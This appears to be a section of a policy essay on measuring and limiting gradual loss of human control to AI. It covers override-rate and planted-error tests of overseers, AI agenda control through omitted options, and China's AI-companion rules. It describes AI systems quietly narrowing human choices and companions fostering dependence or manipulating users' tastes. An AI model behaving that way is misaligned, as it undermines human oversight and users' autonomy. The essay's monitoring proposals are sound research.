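| Human share of decisions | Who settles loans, hirings and contracts | A human signature may be a formality |
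| Whether policy follows public opinion | Whether voters still steer the government | It looks perfect if AI systems shape the opinions too |
| Whether people can reverse a delegated decision | Whether they could take back control | A rehearsal is easier than a real dispute |
| Repeated surveys of the same people (panels) | How individuals' wants change | Those who change most may stop answering |
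| Choices after a period without the system | Whether a taste lasts | People may return only because their friends are there |
| Agreement between earlier and later selves | Whether people would have accepted the change beforehand | It treats growing up as a fault |
| Time spent together | An early change in social life | Two people on their phones count as together |
| Partnership | A change closer to births | Marriages can fall while cohabitation rises |
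| Desired family size by cohort | Whether wishes differ between generations | People may wish only for what they expect to get |

### Who is really deciding?

Income is the easiest measure of influence to track. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, according to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues, so a lasting fall would be noticeable. They also propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend unsupervised. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

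Counting how much people use AI is not enough. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered, since many are glad to get more done. It contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI system and picks from its outputs. The post recommends also interviewing users and checking whether people can predict what a system will do.

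RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. A sharp fall in the override rate can make it seem that people have almost stopped checking when the AI has improved. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of bus contracts and a clerk catches four in five of those mistakes, so she overrides it in 8% of cases. If the system improves until it errs in only 2%, and she still catches four in five, she will override it in 1.6%.

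The online post proposes a better test, which is to send overseers cases they should reject and see whether they do. If the clerk catches 40 of 50 planted errors this year but only 10 of 50 in five years, she is probably reading the contracts less carefully. A commenter adds that oversight can also fail when someone notices a problem but fears being held liable, or when people respond slowly to a correct warning. The test should therefore follow each planted error until someone corrects it.

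Neither test would detect what Boudreaux calls agenda control, in which an AI system influences a decision by choosing which options people see. If the system leaves out a bus route that the council has never heard of, the council can't override the omission. Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, and councillors could do the same for a random sample of decisions. Researchers could then count how many of the councillors' options the system had left out, and check whether any were better than the ones it showed. This would work only while the councillors could still think of options by themselves.

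Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a more mathematical measure based on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. A five-member council that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If AI systems held two seats, only one of the ten would consist entirely of people, and if they held three, they could decide everything without a human vote. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The process ends when one minimal coalition decides every question.

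In the imagined country, people hold all five seats, so someone who counted only votes would see no loss of influence. The model also covers agenda control, but to apply it, researchers would have to find out who really sets the options, which is much harder than reading a list of council members.

Evidence that policy follows public opinion is hard to interpret, because AI systems could influence both. Researchers could therefore focus on changes in opinion that have a known cause other than AI. For example, if a flood makes residents want higher river walls, researchers could check whether the next budget pays for them.

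*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can delegate a decision and still keep the power to take it back. That power therefore needs its own measure. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the expertise. Once a year, a town could have its clerks estimate the cost of a randomly chosen contract without AI, and record how long it took and how good the estimate was.

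### Has the taste itself changed?

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results can't come from a new generation replacing an older one, but some people drop out. Suppose half of 1,000 people like AI companionship and nobody changes their mind. If 60% of those who like it answer a second survey and only 20% of the others do, supporters will make up 300 of the 400 replies, and support will seem to have risen from 50% to 75%. Comparing each person's two answers removes that error, but people whose feelings changed may be more likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues, who lost most of the Character.AI users in their study within about a year, used a statistical correction that estimates who was likely to drop out, but such corrections rest on assumptions that can't be checked without the missing people's answers.

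The questions should ask people to make choices as well as report feelings. Someone's idea of "a satisfying social life" can change without her noticing, but a choice between two hours with a friend and two hours with an AI companion, at the same cost, means roughly the same thing in 2026 and 2036. People's behavior can be even more informative. Kirk and colleagues recorded whether participants said goodbye to an AI system when given the chance to leave. Making the system warmer affected whether they said goodbye only among people who had used it for a month, so a single-session study would not have detected the effect.

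Taking a system away for a while can help show whether it has changed people's tastes or whether they were only responding to the options it offered. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment with podcasts on Spotify. The experiment had large effects on the number and variety of podcasts users followed, but these effects shrank quickly once it ended, and some disappeared. If AI's effects on social life faded in the same way, they would be a response to the current options and not a lasting change in what people wanted.

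The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants, is a good model for such a test. The control group gave them up for one day, so that both groups would have more similar expectations and similar reasons to stay in the trial. Two weeks after the trial ended, those who had abstained for longer reported much less AI use than the control group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. A researcher with only the survey would have concluded that a short break changes how much people use AI, but the records leave that in doubt.

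Researchers could also ask people in advance about changes they might undergo. In 2026 they might ask Tom whether he would be glad or sorry if, five years later, he preferred an AI's company to his band's. In 2031 they could show him his answer. He might say that his earlier answer was wrong, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that he had lost anything. Comparing groups would be more informative. If 20% of people without the AI rejected their earlier standards and 35% of those with it did, the AI might account for the extra 15 points. Disagreement can also appear much sooner. In Anthropic's data, some Claude users gave low ratings after acting on Claude's advice.

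### Early signs in family life

Time together can change within weeks, partnership within a few years, and completed fertility only after decades, so researchers would like to use the faster measures to predict the slower ones. Companies do something similar when they use a week of clicks, which they call a surrogate, to predict six months of activity.

A surrogate can stop predicting a long-term outcome when someone targets the surrogate directly. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on the seventh day rises, but it may no longer predict activity on the sixtieth. Similarly, a town that paid for weekly dinners would increase the time people spent together, perhaps without producing any couples. The experts at the workshop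 agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments. Until someone runs one on AI and family life, a fall in shared dinners is a reason to look more closely, but researchers can't use it to estimate how many fewer children will be born.

Desired family size is most useful when researchers ask each cohort the same question at the same age. They should ask about people's own plans as well as their ideals, since Americans' answers to the two questions have followed different trends. If people spent less time together and fewer had partners, but desired family size held steady, it would be more likely that people were failing to get what they wanted than that their preferences had changed.

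### Indices and prototypes

Several groups have begun to build measures of AI's influence, though Moon and Boudreaux say no widely accepted ones exist. The most developed published index is thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve*, a small independent project. It scores AI's influence from 0 to 100 in nine areas, including content moderation, lending, medical diagnosis and education, and averages the results. The overall score was 45.8 in the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025. This increase moved the score from the "nominal" band, which ends at 40, into the "elevated" band.

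The score combines direct evidence, such as the share of moderation that is automatic, with surveys and other indirect signs. As thinkwright makes clear, it doesn't mean that AI makes 46% of decisions. The score also depends on how much weight each area gets. If moderation scored 90 and education 30, the average would be 60 with equal weights but 45 if education counted three times as much. The project may revise earlier scores when its sources or rules improve, although it keeps the old ones available. The score is a useful record of how far AI has spread, but it could rise either because people are losing control or because they are getting better tools.

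*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. This measure would help detect a case the *AI Delegation Curve* would miss, in which people as a whole keep control of AI but only a few have any say.

AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* proposes a risk score. Researchers would test how often AI models make errors, or encourage people to hand over control, under conditions such as time pressure. They would then use daily questionnaires and people's own AI conversations to estimate how often people give up oversight in similar conditions, and combine the two estimates. The result would be an expected loss, so a rare but very harmful failure could score as high as a common minor one. The project is at an early stage and has no results. *Tracking AI Influence*, a prototype website, takes the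 simpler approach of gathering indicators and news in one place.

A dashboard of separate figures seems more useful to me than a single score. *The Agentic Economy* argues that investment, firms' use of AI, robots, electricity demand and jobs need separate series because they measure different things. The same applies to human influence, since in a single average, a rise in people's income could hide a more important fall in their ability to reverse decisions. Boudreaux says that RAND is working on "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

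### Studies worth starting now

A company that plans to release an AI companion gradually could choose by lottery which places get it first. For example, it could randomly select 100 of 200 towns to receive the companion two years before the rest. The early and late towns would be alike on average in rents, religion and everything else, unlike the places that got the iPhone first and those that got it later. Comparing whole towns would also capture effects that spread between people. A woman without a companion might have nobody to see because her friends stay in with theirs. A trial that compared her with those friends would find little difference, even though the companions had changed all their lives.

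This design needs many towns as well as many births, because a factory closure can reduce births across a whole town. It can compare towns only until the last one gets the companion. Two years might be enough to see changes in time together and some changes in partnership, but it is far too short to measure completed fertility.

To measure longer-term effects, companies would need to withhold a feature from a randomly chosen group of volunteers for years. Such a test, called a holdout, is rare. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical experiments last between three days and three months. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes two long-term tests on the Chinese app WeChat. Because such tests are expensive, the app's search team ran no other long-term tests of single features during the study period. One of the two had 667,206 users with the new feature and 665,830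 without it. Even if every user had been a woman of childbearing age with the American birth rate, it would have taken more than two years to record 80,000 births in each group.

Long tests sometimes reverse the results of short ones. Facebook turned off some of its filters against low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Such reversals seem uncommon. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the results at two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results at two months. But two months is a short time for tastes to change, and both companies measured how much people used their products rather than what they wanted from life.

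Holdouts for AI would face two further problems. First, people in the holdout could use a rival company's AI companion. If half of them did, and it had the same effect, a 1% difference in births would shrink to 0.5%, and the study would need 320,000 births in each group instead of 80,000. Second, the product would keep changing, so a five-year trial would measure the combined effect of many versions. That is reasonable for studying drift, but it wouldn't show which version caused the change. Adding a new holdout group each year would help narrow down the cause.

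Researchers should register their predictions before seeing results. They might predict that after three years people with the companion will spend at least 5% less time with friends, and state what result would prove them wrong. Registering predictions also helps keep a long study focused on its aim. *SQR* (2018), a paper on online experiments, says that companies usually leave long holdouts running and eventually end them without learning anything, and it recommends starting one only with a clear aim.

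A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. An AI companion can't change births in the first few months after its release, because those babies were already conceived. If births differ between the groups in those months, something else is responsible. Researchers can also run experiments that vary how people use AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI system. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal, so the daily habit of opening the app can't explain the change. In separate experiments, Shi and colleagues let people choose between a human and an AI listener, then assigned them one at random. A five-minute conversation with the AI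 made people more willing to choose AI the next time, including those who had asked for a human.

OpenAI worked with Shi and colleagues and gave them access to users' conversation data, which outsiders seldom get. Researchers running a long study would need to know which group the company had assigned each user to, when each person used the system, which version they had, and roughly what they used it for. The company could sort conversations into types such as "personal" and "practical" without handing over the text. It would not know which users had children, but with participants' consent, a national statistics office could link the company's records of companion use to a birth register and give researchers only totals for each group. Records from before a release are especially valuable because nobody can recreate them later.

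Logs without a comparison group would still be hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time in its user feedback data, but could not establish why. The assistant may have changed, or different people may have started using it or rating their conversations.

### What would count against drift?

A long trial that found almost no difference in tastes between people with and without AI companions would be strong evidence against the drift hypothesis, provided that the trial was large enough. For example, a trial with 8,000 births in each group could not rule out a 3% fall in births even if it found no difference, because two standard errors of the difference would be 3.2%.

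If people who stopped using a companion soon returned to their old friends and plans, as Spotify users mostly lost their new podcast habits, that would also be evidence against a lasting change in taste. The companion might still reduce births while people used it, but it would do so by changing their incentives, and a better alternative could reverse the effect. If individuals recovered but whole towns did not, a change in norms would be the more likely explanation.

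The hypothesis would look weaker on influence if AI spread widely while overseers kept catching planted errors, officials kept proposing their own options, and towns took back some delegated decisions when residents asked. Sahoo could reply that a captured culture conceals itself, so these successes might not last. If supporters of the hypothesis accepted that reply for every favourable result, no such result could count against it, so they should say in advance how many years of these results would change their minds.

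## What could be done about it, and who would decide?

The most ambitious rules on AI companions so far took effect in China on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), issued them in April. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They exclude customer service, work assistants and study tools that don't do this. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

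### What China requires

Companies may not offer a virtual partner or relative to anyone under 18, and they need a parent's consent to offer any other service of this kind to a child under 14. Some of the rules protect adults too. Article 8 forbids companies to pander to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships, or to manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Under Article 10, companies may not aim to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them addicted.

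A company also has to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, show a warning when someone seems dependent, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the system must end the conversation without trying to prolong it. Users have a right to copy or delete their chat histories. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is very little for a large company, but the agencies can also order a service to close.

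The final rules are milder than the draft described in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The draft would have required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly brought up self-harm, and required companies to get consent before training AI models on any conversation. The final rules require companies to intervene in such cases and contact a guardian or emergency contact, and to get separate consent only for sensitive personal information. The regulator had invited comments on the draft, but it is unclear whose comments influenced the final rules.

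The rules don't forbid adults from having AI partners, but Tencent shut down the custom characters in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba shut down theirs in Doubao and Qwen by 15 July. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, though it is unclear how many had a companion. ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, which had about 3.9 million monthly users that month, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*.

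Cost seems to have been part of the reason. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026) quotes Zhou Hongyi, the founder of a Chinese security company, who thinks platforms wanted to stop spending money on companions that brought high risk and low returns. The state set the duties, but the companies decided to withdraw a feature from millions of adults that the law still allowed them to use.

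### Was it about births?

Officials have not given low birth rates as a reason for the rules, and none of the 32 articles in the rules mentions births. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, reports that an official at the internet regulator spoke of healthy development of the technology, national security, minors' mental well-being and data security. The Star quotes an article written for the regulator by the head of a cyberspace research institute, who warned of addiction, withdrawal from real social circles and weaker empathy.

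The idea that the government also wants more babies comes from analysts, reporters and the public. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions Because Not Enough Babies*, quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, as saying that companions could take people "out of the marriage market". Compton (2026), in *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*, reports the same motive. This motive is plausible because the government is urging young women to marry and have children. But if births were its main concern, it would have more reason to keep adults away from AI partners than to keep children away, and the outright ban covers only minors.

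Sheehan wondered whether 15 million Chinese women might one day say they had no children because their partner was a chatbot. That would be roughly one in twenty Chinese women of childbearing age. If they would otherwise have had as many children as other women, births would fall by about 5%, a noticeable drop but small compared with the decline China has already had.

No one has yet published measurements of the rules' effect on births, partnership or loneliness. Babies conceived after the shutdown won't be born until spring 2027. The big companies also closed their companions nationwide within about two weeks, so researchers have no unaffected towns for comparison. Closing them town by town, in an order drawn by lottery, would have provided some.

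The best evidence so far is about how users reacted. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social network. Some users moved their companions to other services or rebuilt them, some kept the old records in case access came back, and others gave up. People who post about a loss probably cared more than most users, so the study can't show how many turned to human company instead.

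### Laws elsewhere

In regulating AI companions, American states have mostly tried to prevent suicide and protect children, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* explains. The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions, but its AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation.

| Law | Main requirements | Does it limit dependence in adults? |
|---|---|---|
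| California, SB 243 | Disclose that the companion is an AI if users might think otherwise; guard against suicide content; remind known minors to take breaks every three hours | No |
| New York, S3008C | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind them that they are talking to a computer | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Guard against self-harm; avoid manipulative tactics with minors, such as pretending to feel abandoned | No |
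| European Union, AI Act | Don't use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Only where it amounts to such harm |
| China, Interim Measures | Don't induce dependence or aim to replace social contact | Yes, though the limit is vague |

California also lets users sue for damages, while China relies on officials to review services before and after launch. Singer and Sheehan pointed out in February that neither approach had been tested at scale.

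One country's regulator can also affect people elsewhere. In 2023, the makers of the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority took action against them. Yuan and colleagues cite research in which users felt their companion had become someone else. Many of these users lived outside Italy and had no say over its regulator.

### Changing what systems aim for

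A law could also target the incentive to change people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed lowering a recommender's score when users' tastes move away from what they would otherwise have been. In the earlier example, Tom's video app got 300 minutes of viewing over ten sessions if it left him alone and 550 if it turned him into a fan of celebrity feuds. He had the new taste in nine of those sessions. If engineers deducted λ minutes for each one, changing him would score

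550 − 9λ

This is less than 300 if λ is above about 28. A λ of 30 would be enough for any number of sessions, because the new taste never adds more than 30 minutes to a session. In the researchers' simulations, recommenders with this kind of penalty avoided manipulative shifts and still kept viewers engaged.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the tastes Tom would have had without the app. A company could estimate them from a randomly chosen group of users who see a plain list of new videos. The penalty would also discourage changes Tom might welcome, such as a new liking for jazz. Since the company would lose viewing time with a higher λ, someone outside it would have to set or check the figure.

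Another option is to forbid companies from selecting AI systems based on how attached people become to them. China's ban on making dependence a goal is close to this, but the faulty version of Tom's app won its ten-session test even though nobody had that goal. A rule against causing dependence, intended or not, would cover that case, but regulators would then have to measure dependence. Just Security notes that the safety assessments China requires have no separate category for emotional dependence.

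A regulator could watch for the pattern found in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where warm AI systems lost much of their extra appeal but left users wanting more AI companionship than cold ones did. The regulator would still have to decide how much desire for AI companionship is too much, and a lonely widower might reasonably object to the limit. Any rule would also have to bind all companies, because a company that made its companion less absorbing while its rivals did not would lose customers to them.

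### Rights to leave, look and reset

Users could have more say if they had a right to take their data elsewhere. Chinese users have a right to copy their chats, but Yuan and colleagues found that a copy often wasn't enough. Some people loaded years of messages into another app and found that the new companion didn't draw on them or used the same loving words in an unfamiliar way. Others felt that their companion had returned.

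Moving also left people dependent on the new company. Running an AI model at home avoids some of that dependence, but it takes equipment and skill, and one user who was advised to do this replied that they had no computer. More fundamentally, a right to switch protects people from a company but doesn't protect them from dependence on AI companionship, and it may prolong that dependence.

If users had a right to see what a system has learned, Tom's app would have to tell him why it showed him feuds, and he could apply Colburn's test for covert influence himself. A right to reset would let him clear the app's record of him and start again as a new user, but he would still have his new taste. People who like their new tastes would also have no reason to reset. An annual reset by default would reach them too, though many would find it a nuisance.

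### Keeping people in charge of decisions

Rights over personal data do little to stop a town council from approving whatever its AI system drafts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI systems' autonomy in some areas and restricting their ownership of assets. They also suggest taxing AI-generated income and using some of the money to support human participation. These measures would slow people's loss of influence by keeping them useful, or at least by giving them financial support.

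A country that requires a human to approve every large contract may lose business to competing countries that don't, and the official responsible may start approving contracts without reading them. Taxes on AI income also depend on a government that still listens to people after it no longer needs their work.

Maintaining people's skills may be cheaper than keeping people in every decision. Suppose an AI system can prepare a bus contract for $100 and a clerk can do it for $1,000. If clerks prepare one contract in twenty to stay in practice, the average cost rises only to $145. The American aviation regulator took a similar approach in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that constant use of automatic systems was eroding their skills. Practice keeps people able to take over from automatic systems, but it doesn't give them a reason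 to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to strengthen people's influence directly. They suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that could negotiate for individuals at machine speed. A delegate could read every draft timetable for a resident who doesn't have time to. But it would be well placed to change what she wants, so it would need the same checks as Tom's app. They also call for research into how to align whole systems of institutions with people, since fixing one institution at a time may not be enough. No one has yet run a large trial of any of these proposals against gradual disempowerment.

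### Different communities and citizens' assemblies

Governments could also protect communities that use AI differently or hardly at all. Towns, schools and religious groups could set their own limits on AI use. According to Hanson, such variety helps cultures correct mistakes. The Amish have kept a distinct way of life inside a rich country, but their example doesn't show that such variety would protect everyone else's influence. The differences between communities might become superficial if they all used the same few AI models.

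Protecting a community can mean letting parents restrict their children's choices. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the court should also have heard what the children wanted. A community that limited AI would raise the same problem unless its children could learn about other ways of life and were free to leave.

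Citizens' assemblies are a way to decide such questions together. An assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. An assembly could consider which decisions a council may hand to AI, for how long, and who may take them back. Its members would have time to think about a subject that most voters find dull.

In Ireland, an assembly with 99 randomly chosen members recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and the next year about 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. In France, 150 citizens drew up climate proposals that President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly therefore has real influence only if politicians must respond to its proposals or voters make the final decision.

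Whoever chooses an assembly's question and experts can steer its result. If AI systems prepared the briefing papers for an assembly on delegating decisions to AI, they could change the members' preferences, which is the problem the assembly was meant to examine. The members could ask for papers from rival systems and from people who had not used AI. They could also give every delegation an end date, so that it would lapse unless a later assembly renewed it.

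### Why opting out alone does little

Switching off an AI companion, which many people would offer as an answer to all these proposals, only prevents harms that affect only the user. It does little for someone who wants company, because her friends may still be at home with their AI companions. The teenagers in Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's tipping model were stuck for the same reason.

There is evidence that people know they are in this kind of trap. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. Many students valued TikTok while others had it but would have preferred a world without it. They wanted about $59 on average to give it up if everyone else kept it, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included,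 give it up.

Phone-free schools try to solve such a problem with a shared rule. A pupil who puts her phone away at lunch gains little if her friends are looking at theirs, but the whole class can talk if all the phones are in lockers. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Those at schools with strict phone rules used their phones less at school but not detectably less overall, and their mental well-being was no better. The study wasn't an experiment, so the schools may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a shared limit can clear phones from a place for a few hours while having little effect on the rest of the day.

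A limit on AI companions would therefore probably need to be paired with other things for people to do. A town could agree to go without them one evening a week and keep its sports halls and cafés open late that night. China's shutdown took companions away from many people at once but didn't bring those people together. Fu (2026) interviewed Song Wenxin, a designer, for *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*. Song had relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age there, and closing the app would not have found her a friend.

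### When the state shapes what people want

A government that discourages AI companionship to protect human influence is also trying to influence what people want. It may be no better at this than a company, and it can use police to enforce its policy. Li Linlin, who lost an AI boyfriend after two years, told Fu it felt as if parents had forced them apart.

The Chinese rules partly support this objection. Article 8, which protects users from emotional dependence, also forbids content that violates "core socialist values" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The agencies that decide whether an attachment is unhealthy therefore also decide what an AI companion may say about politics. An AI system that had to respect both limits might reduce the company's influence over its user while increasing the state's.

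Population policy gives more reason for caution. In 1966 Romania's communist government banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and modern contraception was hard to get. The total fertility rate jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 in a year, but fell back to about 2.1 by 1983 as women found ways around the ban. Thousands died from unsafe abortions before the government fell in 1989. China erred in the other direction by limiting most couples to one or two children until 2021. Officials fined many who had more and forced some women to have abortions or sterilisations. China's government now wants more births, and since it reversed its view within a generation, it can't be very sure that its present view is correct.

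But doing nothing would let companies go on shaping people's wants for profit. A government can also act without favouring one way of life. If it builds flats that Marta could afford, she can have the child she already wants, and Tom can go on travelling. The research on low fertility found that cash for births has had modest effects, but couples are free to turn the money down, whereas a tax on childless people or a ban on contraception would punish those who refuse to have children.

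### Telling influence from control

Three tests could help people to separate influence they can contest from control. One is openness, which means that whoever is doing the influencing states the real aim and that the policy still works when people know it. Another is reversibility, meaning that people can undo the policy and most of its effects. There should also be a real chance to refuse, at a cost that ordinary people can bear. The tests apply to companies as well as governments:

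| Case | Is the aim open? | Can people reverse it? | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania's abortion ban | Yes, the government wanted more births | No, not without removing the government | Only by breaking the law |
| A phone-free school | Yes | Yes, the school can drop the rule next term | Not during school hours |
| China's rules and the shutdown that followed | The health aims are, but any aim of raising births is not | Officials can revise the rules, but deleted companions may be gone for good | Adults can use another app, though not always keep the same companion |
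| A video app that teaches Tom to like feuds | No | Only in part, since a reset leaves his taste in place | Yes, by leaving the app |

Romania passes the test of openness but fails the others, so openness alone isn't enough. A phone-free school limits students' ability to refuse, but this is easier to defend when the rule applies to children for a few hours a day and parents can vote it out.

Users in China have suggested changes that would bring the rules closer to passing. The users Yuan and colleagues studied proposed stronger protection for minors, adult choice over the kind of relationship, clear explanations, appeals, longer notice and complete exports of their data. One wrote that verification or a reasonable charge would have been acceptable if existing relationships could continue. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone she would prefer better platform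 regulation to outright bans.

The chance to refuse is the easiest of the three to fake, because a government can offer a choice and then heavily penalise one answer. The town with a weekly evening without companions could guard against this by letting anyone stay at home without a penalty and holding a secret ballot after two years on whether to continue. If the council cancelled the ballot because a poll suggested that residents would vote no, residents would know that they no longer had control over the evening.
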